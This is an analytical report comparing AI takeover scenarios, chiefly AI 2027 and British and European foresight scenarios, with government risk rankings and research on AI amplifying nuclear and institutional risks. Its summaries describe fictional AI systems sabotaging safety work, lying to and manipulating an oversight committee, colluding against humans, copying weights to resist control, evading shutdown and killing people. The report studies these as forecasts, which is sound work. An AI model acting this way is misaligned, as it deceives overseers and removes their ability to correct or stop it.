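AI 2027 treats its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as more reliable than the rest, because those mostly extend existing trends. It says the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story. From October 2027, the story guesses at the strategy of systems cleverer than its writers, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

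### Up to the vote

The leading American company is a fictional firm called OpenBrain. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is short of chips. In 2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into one project, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

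OpenBrain trains two successors. The second, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, but it has the wrong goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, while the trainers could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. It has learned to care about continuing its research, gaining influence and not being shut down, and it is indifferent to what people want. The agent that kept going to the coin's old position learned the wrong goal for the same reason.

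In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging their work. The evidence is circumstantial, and the company already depends on Agent-4 for most of its research and for its defence against hackers. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Those who want to keep using it point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

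AI 2027 splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the takeover ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two people changing their minds would turn one future into the other. The close vote is partly a narrative device. Many other branches were explored during the writing, and the story could have split at earlier moments, such as the American decision in August 2027 not to pursue China's interest in an arms control treaty.

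### How people hand over control

In AI 2027, AI research is the first job that people hand over to AI systems. OpenBrain's managers do this because they want to outpace China and their American competitors. By June 2027, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. After the company's oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4, the system designs its successor, Agent-5, and makes it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written rules. OpenBrain's staff lose control over the goals of future systems without choosing to, because they have delegated the research that determines those goals.

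Agent-5 then starts advising the people in charge. It understands office politics better than anyone at OpenBrain and makes sure the Oversight Committee sees only reassuring evidence. The committee gives it more freedom to run data centres, lobby the government and help with defence research. By December 2027, cabinet members, leading members of Congress and generals can consult it directly, and most of them talk to it for hours a day. Officials who refuse to use it are outcompeted by rivals who do.

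AI 2027 identifies December 2027 as probably the last month when people could still have kept control of their future. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by then, but people could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and waits. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the change so well that they don't mind, and people mock the researchers who had predicted disaster.

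In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and promises weapons to match. The commanders had been uneasy about taking people out of the decision to fight, but they now agree to it. DeepCent's system makes the same case in Beijing about American weapons. By this time the two systems have secretly agreed to back each other against the humans.

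Industry expands alongside the military build-up. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers take jobs there for the high pay. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, and most of their output goes into building more factories.

In 2029 the two AI systems propose a peace treaty. Both countries agree to replace them with Consensus-1, a system the two AIs design together. It supposedly wants both nations to flourish but actually serves its designers' goals. For some months people enjoy peace, generous incomes and cures for most diseases. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

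*AI 2027* dates the takeover to 2030. If takeover means control that people cannot take back, it happens more than two years earlier, and human life gets better for most of the time in between. Figures on the global burden of disease for 2029 would show a great improvement in health. Most of the deaths then occur within hours.

*AI 2027* combines two routes to takeover that most accounts keep separate. Agent-4 and Agent-5 scheme, but they get nearly all their power from people who hand it over for ordinary reasons, such as profit, convenience and fear of a rival. This makes the middle of the story close to *Gradual Disempowerment*, where no AI system needs to rebel. *AI 2027* adds that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The handover is more believable because it doesn't depend on an AI that can talk anyone into anything.

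AI 2027 acknowledges that other steps in its scenario are weaker. It sees no consensus among researchers on what goals such systems would have, and considers it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent, in which case the killing might not happen. It also assumes that by 2027 advanced systems no longer reason in readable English. If they still do, people would notice bad intentions much more easily, and AI 2027 says the story would be considerably more optimistic. The robot economy is also a stretch, because it requires countries to convert their factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War.

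### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts. They catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, find that it has been hiding its discoveries, and shut it down. OpenBrain then builds a weaker system, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 also has the wrong goals, but the researchers can see them and use what they learn to train successors that actually follow the rules.

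OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. To win it back, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

After that, this ending repeats much of the takeover ending. Officials ask AI for advice on nearly everything, robots fill the factories and the armed forces, and the United States and China race to arm. DeepCent's system, which was developed without a slowdown, still has the wrong goals. It secretly offers to betray China to the American system, Safer-4, which reports the offer to the White House. The two systems agree to design Consensus-1, a system whose first duty is to enforce their treaty, even if it later receives conflicting orders or someone tries to retrain it. In 2030 the Chinese government falls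 in a bloodless coup that the AI systems planned, and most countries join a world government under American control.

People give AI systems most of the same functions in both endings of *AI 2027*, so the endings don't differ in whether a handover happens. The slowdown ending turns out well for most people because the American systems have the right goals, which nobody could have confirmed from outside. The researchers in the story know that if they have got Safer-4 wrong, they will find out too late. For the Chinese government, this ending is also a takeover, because its own AI system betrays it and it never regains power.

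This ending also contains a danger that doesn't depend on AI having bad goals. The Oversight Committee, a group of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials, commands systems that could keep it in power indefinitely, and a few members daydream about taking over the world. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power. An appendix describes how a president or chief executive could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person. The authors call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people might muddle through, under optimistic technical assumptions, and don't recommend it as a plan.

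### War and climate

In AI 2027, fear of losing to China drives nearly every important handover of power to AI. It speeds up the automation of research, keeps Agent-4 running after the warning signs and brings AI into the armed forces. In November 2027 of the takeover ending, China is behind, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. The American President turns him down because the United States is winning.

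The United States and China do not go to war in either ending of AI 2027, although the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres and Chinese officials consider invading Taiwan. The AI systems settle the conflict to avoid fighting each other. People welcome the settlement as the end of the danger, but in the takeover ending it removes the last rival that might have stopped Consensus-1.

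*AI 2027* treats war as a cause of takeover rather than as a separate threat. An actual war over Taiwan would probably have changed the plot completely. In the story, a single Taiwanese company makes more than 80% of American AI chips, so an invasion could have set AI back by years while killing a great many people. *AI 2027* gives no estimate of how likely that was.

Climate change doesn't appear in the narrative of *AI 2027*. The nearest things to it are the 38 gigawatts of power that AI uses worldwide in 2026, pollution from the robot factories, and the solar panels that cover the ice caps in 2030. The omission is reasonable for a story that is over in five years, since little of the damage discussed in *Climate Endgame* would arrive that soon. But it means readers can't use the scenario to judge whether AI takeover or climate change is worse.

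### What the authors believed

AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending. The takeover ending is what seemed most plausible to the authors given the earlier events, and the slowdown ending is the most likely way they saw for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

Many readers misunderstood the timing in AI 2027. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode) for the arrival of AI that can match people in every area. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later and ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode and median can easily differ. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the total reaches 50% only at the end of 2030. The authors added a note about this in November 2025, seven months after publication.

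### The dispute over the timeline model

The main dispute about the model behind the first milestone is whether the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling at a steady rate, or faster, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If growth is faster than exponential, small changes in the model's assumptions greatly change its forecast.

Suppose a system can do one-hour tasks today and the next doubling in task length takes four months. It needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, or one working year. That takes 44 months at a steady pace, or about 27 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Reaching tasks of a thousand working years takes seven years at the steady pace and about three at the accelerating one. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 40 months, which no real system can do.

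The *AI 2027* team revised its model in July 2025, which moved the median back by a year and a half. In December it replaced a graph in *AI 2027* because the original curve was drawn incorrectly and had not come from the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They acknowledged that people strongly disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential, and that nobody knows what time horizon, if any finite one, would be long enough to replace human programmers.

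They responded by looking for other evidence, and they now prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up to isolate AI's contribution, which they assume doubles at a regular rate. A speed-up of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. This avoids the question of how long a task has to be, but it still extends a trend well beyond anything people have observed. The new method moved their forecasts only slightly earlier, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose both methods.

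### How the forecast has moved

*AI 2027* contains many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what happened in 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. By July 2026, later data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

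Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's forecasts were moving earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for when coding would be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and none of his colleagues expected it sooner.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

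A study by METR persuaded them. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, a leading AI company, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the findings in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

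METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario.

The world was behind *AI 2027* in July on the story's measurable predictions as a group, and ahead of it in November on how much AI speeds up research at one company. These results are compatible because a process that feeds on itself can begin early even if much else is running late.

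The 80% is the least certain number in the calculation, and METR calls it a very uncertain guess. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.45. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, and progress could be slower in work that is harder to grade.

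The update is about the speed of AI progress, and a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still have good goals or cautious owners. Faster progress leaves less time to find out whether it does, and some people have linked this to the risk of takeover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

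### Five futures from a European think tank

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls and investors leave, to an intelligence explosion. While the AI Futures Project tried to predict what would happen, CFG wants policymakers to test their plans against several futures and keep the plans that work in all of them.

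CFG built the set around whether AI automates its own research and improves rapidly or its progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. It used further factors to arrive at five scenarios, which it chose because they were plausible, varied and thought-provoking.

In the scenario called Plateau, AI companies run out of good training data and money. In one ending, AI is cheap and useful, and people have time to get used to it. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that circulate online to cause a wave of cybercrime. Neither ending includes an AI takeover, and people cause all the damage in the second. In Big AI, a few companies come to dominate, and one ending is about what would happen if even governments could no longer challenge them. In that ending, people lose control to the companies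 that own the AI rather than to the AI itself.

CFG associates the risk of losing control to AI itself with more capable systems. It warns that current oversight methods may fail as models improve, and that commercial and geopolitical rivalry encourages companies to take shortcuts. Takeover is therefore mainly a danger in scenarios with fast progress, as in *AI 2027*.

Plateau also differs from *AI 2027* on war. The United States and China are in a trade war in Plateau too, but talk of an AI arms race dies down once defence analysts decide that AI won't give either side a decisive advantage. Rivalry pushes governments into handing over control only while they believe that the winner will take everything, so that belief may matter more than the hostility between the two countries.

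The scenarios don't include probabilities, presumably because plans also have to work in unlikely futures if those would be bad enough. CFG does consider a future without major disruption unlikely, though, since even today's AI would change work and institutions if everyone used it.

In Plateau, one of CFG's five scenarios, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR found at that time that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. This counts against Plateau's assumptions about data and investment. It isn't a failed prediction by CFG, which never said that Plateau was likely.

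## Government and institutional rankings of future disruptions

*AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios focus on AI, but government planners also have to prepare for wars, floods and cyberattacks. Several public bodies have therefore compared AI with other threats on a single list.

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, published *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), and the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting in Davos, published the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for AI instead of ranking risks. In one of them, an AI system gains control of critical functions. Academics also run horizon scans, and a United States law requires a federal assessment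 of catastrophic risks.

### How the three lists came about

Policy Horizons Canada collected possible disruptions from published research, interviews and workshops, and settled on 35, ranging from a world war to a shortage of skilled immigrants. About 500 people inside and outside the government scored each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They also estimated when each might happen, on a scale from one year to ten or more. The rankings use average scores.

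The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people about 33 risks. They named one top risk for 2026, and the Forum ranked all 33 by how severe respondents expected them to be over the next two years and the next ten.

The Joint Research Centre used a longer process. A network of more than 150 people across the EU institutions sends in signs of change, which analysts distil into "weak signals", early hints of developments that might matter later. In workshops, disaster management professionals paired these signals, with one in each pair assigned at random, and imagined a world in which both had come true. The researchers described each of the ten worlds in a newspaper article from the future. In one, sand from the moon relieves a shortage on Earth. More than 60 participants then traced each world's direct consequences, the further consequences of those, and the risks that resulted.

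The researchers merged 135 mentions of risks into 40 risks in ten clusters. In a separate Delphi survey, 92 people rated the 40 risks, though only 68 answered every question. Participants in a Delphi survey see one another's answers and comments and can revise their own. They judged each risk's scope, from a single person up to nearly all future generations ("pan-generational"), and its severity, which could be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A risk counted as existential if the most common answers were "pan-generational" and "crushing".

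The Joint Research Centre didn't ask about likelihood, arguing that very serious risks call for preparation however probable they are. That is hard to accept as a rule for spending, since no government can prepare equally for everything that might be terrible. But leaving out likelihood avoids asking people for probabilities they have no good way to estimate.

### Where AI, war and environmental collapse landed

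The table shows the nearest entries on each list. The Canadian entry for extreme weather is about emergency services that can no longer cope with it.

| Threat | Canada, likelihood and impact combined | Canada, impact only | Davos survey, two years | Davos survey, ten years | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6th | Outside top 10 | 30th | 5th | Existential, as "loss of power by humans" |
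| War | Outside top 10 | 1st | 5th | Outside top 10 | Globally catastrophic |
| Ecosystem collapse | 2nd | 2nd | 26th | 2nd | Existential, as "environmental degradation" |
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 5th | 4th | 1st | Existential, as "environmental disasters" |

World war ranked first for impact in Canada but did not make the combined top ten, so the respondents must have thought it fairly unlikely. Policy Horizons Canada suspected they had underrated it and listed it among eight "underanticipated" disruptions that deserve more thought than the scores suggest. It noted that people sometimes judge a disaster improbable because they find it too hard to imagine.

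AI ranked tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. In the overall ranking, it still placed above several disruptions that respondents thought more likely, such as Canadians being unable to afford to live alone, because those scored lower on impact. On average, respondents expected the AI disruption in about six years and ecosystem collapse in about seven.

In the Davos survey, AI rose further between the two-year and ten-year lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low on the two-year list because respondents think the danger is still some way off, or because they count it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The second explanation is plausible, because misinformation came second on the two-year list and AI helps spread it.

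Armed conflict fell at least six places over the longer period, leaving the top ten, because respondents expected other risks to worsen more. The only risk they expected to become less severe was geoeconomic confrontation, which includes measures such as sanctions and trade restrictions. Changes in rank and severity score can also differ at the top of the list. AI rose 25 places and ecosystem collapse 24, but the severity score of ecosystem collapse worsened more than that of any other risk.

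AI ranked eighth when respondents named a single top risk for 2026, but 30th by severity for the two years to 2028. The first ranking counts only top choices, and these were spread over so many risks that 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, were enough to put AI eighth. The severity ranking also reflects the opinions of respondents who did not choose AI.

### What people were rating

None of the three lists has an entry for AI takeover. Policy Horizons Canada's entry "Artificial intelligence runs wild" describes a society that can't keep up with fast-moving AI and doesn't understand where people are using it. The longer description covers privacy, bias, manipulation and the water and energy that AI consumes. It comes closest to takeover when it mentions AI exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The respondents' modest impact scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would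 have rated a permanent loss of control.

Policy Horizons Canada also asked which disruptions would make others more likely. It found close links between uncontrolled AI, cyberattacks, failing democracies, overwhelmed emergency services, powerful billionaires and the loss of a shared sense of truth, and concluded that all six were more likely than their scores implied. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people who expect AI to weaken democracy may already have allowed for that when they scored the breakdown of democracy, and the survey covered only seven disruptions chosen in advance. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) covers only AI and offers ten insights into how it might develop.

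The entry in the Davos survey, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", is broader still. The World Economic Forum discusses it in terms of labour markets, societies and global security. One respondent might have been thinking of mass unemployment and another of autonomous weapons, but both answers would have counted towards the same score.

The European entry looks most like a takeover, since the survey rated "loss of power by humans" as existential. But the Joint Research Centre describes two very different ways this could happen. AI could surpass human abilities and shift the balance of power, or legal reforms could give animals and ecosystems rights equal to those of people. Much of the discussion is about the second. The Centre warns that political representation for animals could make consensus very hard to reach, and that protecting habitats could leave less room for housing. The conclusions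 describe a dilemma in which saving the environment would avert one existential risk but might cause another by taking power from humans.

This emphasis probably comes from the starting material. None of the 20 weak signals behind the ten imagined worlds is mainly about advanced AI. AI comes up mostly as a source of bias in online democracy and of poor decisions. The survey also gave participants little context for each risk, which some complained about. The existential rating can't be taken as participants' view of AI takeover, because nobody knows how many of them were thinking of AI.

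The rating for loss of power is weakly supported. On scope, 53% of answers were "pan-generational", and on severity, 50% were "crushing". If the same people answered both questions, between 3% (53 + 50 − 100) and 50% of them chose both. The central question in any takeover scenario is whether people could switch the machines off. Some participants thought they could, and so considered the risk manageable.

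The Joint Research Centre may also have rated war too low. For both armed conflict and environmental disasters, the most common answers were "trans-generational", meaning several generations, and "crushing". For armed conflict, 71% chose "crushing". For environmental disasters, 79% chose "crushing" and 48% chose "trans-generational". The Centre called environmental disasters existential and armed conflict only globally catastrophic, although neither is existential under the Centre's own rule.

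The threshold for "globally catastrophic" is very low here. A risk qualifies if its scope is at least global and its severity at least endurable. Of the 40 risks, 29 qualified, including price-fixing by cartels. Kemp and colleagues reserve the term for the loss of a quarter of humanity.

### Loss of control in the British scenarios

The British scenarios go into much more detail about AI. The Government Office for Science made the first set in 2023 and published it in 2025, using the method behind the ten scenarios for Earth in a thousand years. With help from more than 70 experts, the team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, producing 32 combinations. They removed all but 13 as incoherent, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

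The June 2026 update has six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, its adoption, job losses, and how far countries cooperate. The Government Office for Science now treats job losses separately from adoption, which brings the total to six. Each uncertainty is scored from 1 to 5, and the ends of the scale are relative to the present, so even a 1 for capability means systems well beyond those of early 2026. The table omits the scores for access and job losses.

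| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Cooperation | Human control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | AI agents make mistakes such as deleting emails, but people often limit their autonomy |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Rogue systems occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | People stay involved in most tasks |
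| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | People overrule AI less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | A system with hidden goals controls critical systems |

In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029. The developers of the leading American system don't know that it picked up goals during training that lead it to resist human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. The United States and China are in an arms race, so officials dismiss the warnings and give the system control of critical functions. People still sign off on major decisions, but they struggle to understand the system's recommendations and almost always approve them.

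This scenario is very close to the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, including the leaked memo and the people who talk to AI for hours a day. The main difference is that this one stops in 2030, when the system has great power but has not yet used it openly. The scenario doesn't establish whether people could still take that power back. The outlook to 2040 only lists possibilities, such as the system disrupting infrastructure or persuading powerful people to keep its position. In the most extreme case, the Government Office for Science considers the threat existential.

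Open Frontier is more surprising because AI systems escape control even though progress has slowed. The danger comes from powerful models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove their safeguards and nobody can monitor every copy. Operators lose control when a model has the wrong goals, someone sabotages it, or failures spread from one agent to another. The rogue systems cause service outages and serious harm but don't take over a society. CFG associated loss of control with more capable systems, but Open Frontier suggests that weaker ones could also escape if enough copies were in circulation.

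In Transformation Economy, people gradually lose control even though security scores 4 out of 5. The score measures whether AI systems do what their operators intend and how well people prevent misuse, but not how many decisions people still make themselves. Companies hand over whole projects to AI systems that follow instructions, and the outlook to 2040 has humans becoming "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes this process, which would be easy to miss on a grid that scored only safety.

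The scenarios cover war under cooperation between countries, and it can speed up or slow down AI development. In Take-Off, fear of falling behind speeds up the handover, and AI also shortens the time for military decisions and makes a miscalculation more likely. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of computing power and slows progress. Climate change isn't one of the six uncertainties, so the scenarios can't be used to compare it with takeover.

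The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, and it assumes that the British government does nothing about AI. This makes sense for testing policies, but it means that Take-Off partly describes what happens without a British response. AI could also advance faster than it does in Take-Off. Five months after the scenario's publication, the AI Futures Project was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the breakthrough in Take-Off.

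### What a score can't show

On a scale from 1 to 5, a disaster bad enough to score a 5 would get the same score if it were a thousand times worse. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed AI experts using a scale on which more than a million deaths or losses of $100 billion rate the same as a threat to humanity's existence.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. On the scale used, "catastrophic" could mean anything from a very expensive accident to extinction.

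Suppose a planner compares two hypothetical risks over the next ten years. A regional famine has a 10% chance and would kill 2 million people. A nuclear war has a 2% chance and would kill 2 billion, about as many as Xia and colleagues estimated for a war between India and Pakistan. On the planner's scale, a likelihood of 5% to 20% scores 3, a likelihood of 1% to 5% scores 2, and any event that kills more than a million people scores 5 for impact. The planner multiplies likelihood by impact, which gives the famine 15 and the nuclear war 10.

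If the scale had no top limit and a point were added for every tenfold increase in deaths, more than 10 million deaths would score 6, more than 100 million would score 7, and more than a billion would score 8.

| | Regional famine | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a top limit | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Score without a top limit | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Expected deaths | 10% × 2 million = 200,000 | 2% × 2 billion = 40 million |

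The two risks change places, but the war is only one point ahead. Its expected deaths are 200 times higher, but each point on the impact scale represents a tenfold difference. The Canadian scale is vaguer because it runs from "low" to "high", so each respondent had to decide what a 5 meant.

On a scale without a limit, a very large death toll makes the ranking depend on a very small probability. If the chance of the war were 0.002% instead of 2%, its expected deaths would fall to 40,000 and the famine would rank first again. Few people could say confidently which probability is closer to the truth for a nuclear war, let alone for an AI takeover. A limited scale at least prevents one bad guess from dominating the list.

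Averages also hide extreme opinions. If ten people out of a hundred rate a risk's impact at 5 because they think it could end civilisation, and the other ninety rate it at 2, the average is 2.3. A risk that everyone considers a moderate nuisance could get the same score. This matters particularly for AI because informed people disagree about whether takeover is possible.

Survey rankings reflect respondents' concerns, which follow the news. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Davos survey, the share of respondents who chose extreme weather as the top risk for the current year fell by six percentage points to 8%. On the two-year list, geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first after a year of uncertainty over trade policy, and critical change to Earth's natural systems fell seven places to 24th. The climate can't have become much safer in a year, so tariffs and sanctions probably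 drew respondents' attention away from it.

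## Studies in which AI acts through war, climate and weak institutions

In *AI 2027* and the British Take-Off scenario, an AI system with its own goals gains control of critical functions. Many researchers who study global catastrophe instead treat AI as a risk amplifier, which makes another catastrophe more likely or worse without directly causing it. For example, a false alarm from an AI warning system with no goals of its own could help start a nuclear war.

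Studies of AI acting through war, climate and weak institutions fit a broader change in how researchers study catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes early work in which scientists traced one danger through a simple chain of effects, such as nuclear war leading to firestorms, soot and famine. Much recent work examines how several pressures act together on connected systems. AI is easy to include in this kind of analysis because people are bringing it into weapons, media, laboratories and government at the same time.

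### Five AI issues and no takeover

Dal Prá and colleagues ran a horizon scan in 2024 and published it in *One Earth* in November 2026. Cremades (2026), one of its 30 authors, summarises it. In the scan, a global catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or governance. This definition is looser than the one in *Climate Endgame*, which required both the deaths and the disruption. An AI takeover of government could meet the scan's definition even if nobody died.

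The organisers of the scan asked 32 scientists for global issues that were getting too little attention. The scientists submitted 96 and cut them to the 15 that the majority considered most important. One participant describes this process in *What could go wrong?*, a review of lists of catastrophes. The published scan ranks the 15 issues by expert score.

| Rank | Issue | How it could contribute to a catastrophe |
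|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems | People have less time and less oversight, and hackers have new ways in |
| 2 | Weak states | Debt and distrust leave governments unable to deal with disasters |
| 3 | Cascading food failures | A crop failure or war spreads hunger through trade |
| 4 | Climate displacement | People flee regions that have become too hot, while other crises worsen |
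| 5 | The ocean carbon sink | Oceans may absorb less carbon dioxide and heat, which would speed up warming |
| 6 | Declining ability to establish the truth | Disinformation and bias make it harder to agree on a response |
| 7 | Surveillance states | Rulers use facial recognition and other monitoring to lock in their power |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races | More people can design biological weapons |
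| 9 | Collapse of truth in the age of AI | People can't tell real threats from invented ones |
| 10 | Collisions in orbit | Debris destroys satellites used for communication and navigation |
| 11 | Destruction of major trade hubs | Supply chains break and countries ban exports |
| 12 | Radicalisation driven by ecological damage | Authoritarian movements grow and make environmental problems harder to solve |
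| 13 | Large-scale heat stress | Much of the tropics becomes dangerously hot for large parts of the year |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without enough oversight | Countries stumble into escalation because it is unclear when they are at war |
| 15 | Termination shock | A project to reflect sunlight stops suddenly and temperatures jump |

Cremades counts five issues that centre on AI and six that centre on climate change, but does not list them. The AI issues are presumably numbers 1, 7, 8, 9 and 14, and the climate issues numbers 3, 4, 5, 12, 13 and 15. None of the AI issues involves a system pursuing its own goals. The surveillance state comes closest to a takeover, since citizens could permanently lose control of their society, though to human rulers rather than to AI.

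It is unclear whether any of the scientists proposed takeover, because neither Cremades nor *What could go wrong?* lists the 81 issues they dropped. The organisers wanted emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophe, and takeover is one of the best-known ideas in the field. *What could go wrong?* cites a survey of 31 books and 7 reports in which AI was among the eight risks mentioned most often. A scientist who feared takeover therefore had a good reason to submit something else. However, the final list includes heat stress and failing food systems, neither of which is obscure. The absence of takeover is at most weak evidence that these experts thought it unlikely. Their views on AI also date from 2024, before two years of very fast progress.

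Cremades emphasises that nearly all 15 issues depend on whether governments and international bodies have the capacity and legitimacy to respond. AI and weak institutions could make each other worse. If fake videos destroy trust in public information, people are less likely to follow an evacuation order or accept a tax. A government weakened in this way is unlikely to control how its army and companies use AI. Cremades therefore recommends working on shared causes, such as weak state capacity and fragile food supplies, because dealing with threats one at a time leaves those causes in place.

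### How AI could help start a nuclear war

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) also treats the scan's top issue as the gravest AI danger. The foundation covers five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* had a general chapter on AI. The 2026 edition covers AI only in its military uses, with no explanation in the foreword for the change. The new edition also drops the chapters on pandemics and supervolcanoes, so the foundation may have wanted a shorter list. Another likely reason is that the articles concentrate on what governments could agree on, and governments already negotiate about weapons.

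Several armies use AI decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. The foundation considers military AI dangerous because such systems learn from data and can behave unpredictably in situations that the data didn't cover. A nuclear crisis is likely to be such a situation, since no army has data from a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. An enemy could also hack the systems or feed them false information.

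Speed makes these errors harder to catch. Once one country can respond within minutes, its rivals feel they have to keep up. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who wrote the main article on military AI, warns that leaders might authorise a strike before they fully understand the situation. The foundation adds that AI in nuclear command could make countries less confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. That doubt would give them a reason to fire their missiles early, before an enemy could destroy them.

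A made-up example shows how AI could raise the hazard rate without making any decisions. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, so it raises a false alarm about once every ten years. If officers have enough time to catch 99 out of 100 false alarms, they miss one every 1,000 years on average. If faster weapons and faster advice leave them time to catch only nine out of ten, they miss one every 100 years. The risk grows tenfold even though the warning system is no less accurate.

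Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, disagrees with part of this emphasis in the same publication. He accepts that AI in nuclear command is important, but finds it arguably more worrying that conventional and nuclear warfare are becoming entangled. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that AI had probably helped to train, and damaged more than 40 strategic bombers, which are also part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan argues that the consequences could have been catastrophic if Russia had taken the attack for a deliberate Western attempt to weaken those forces.

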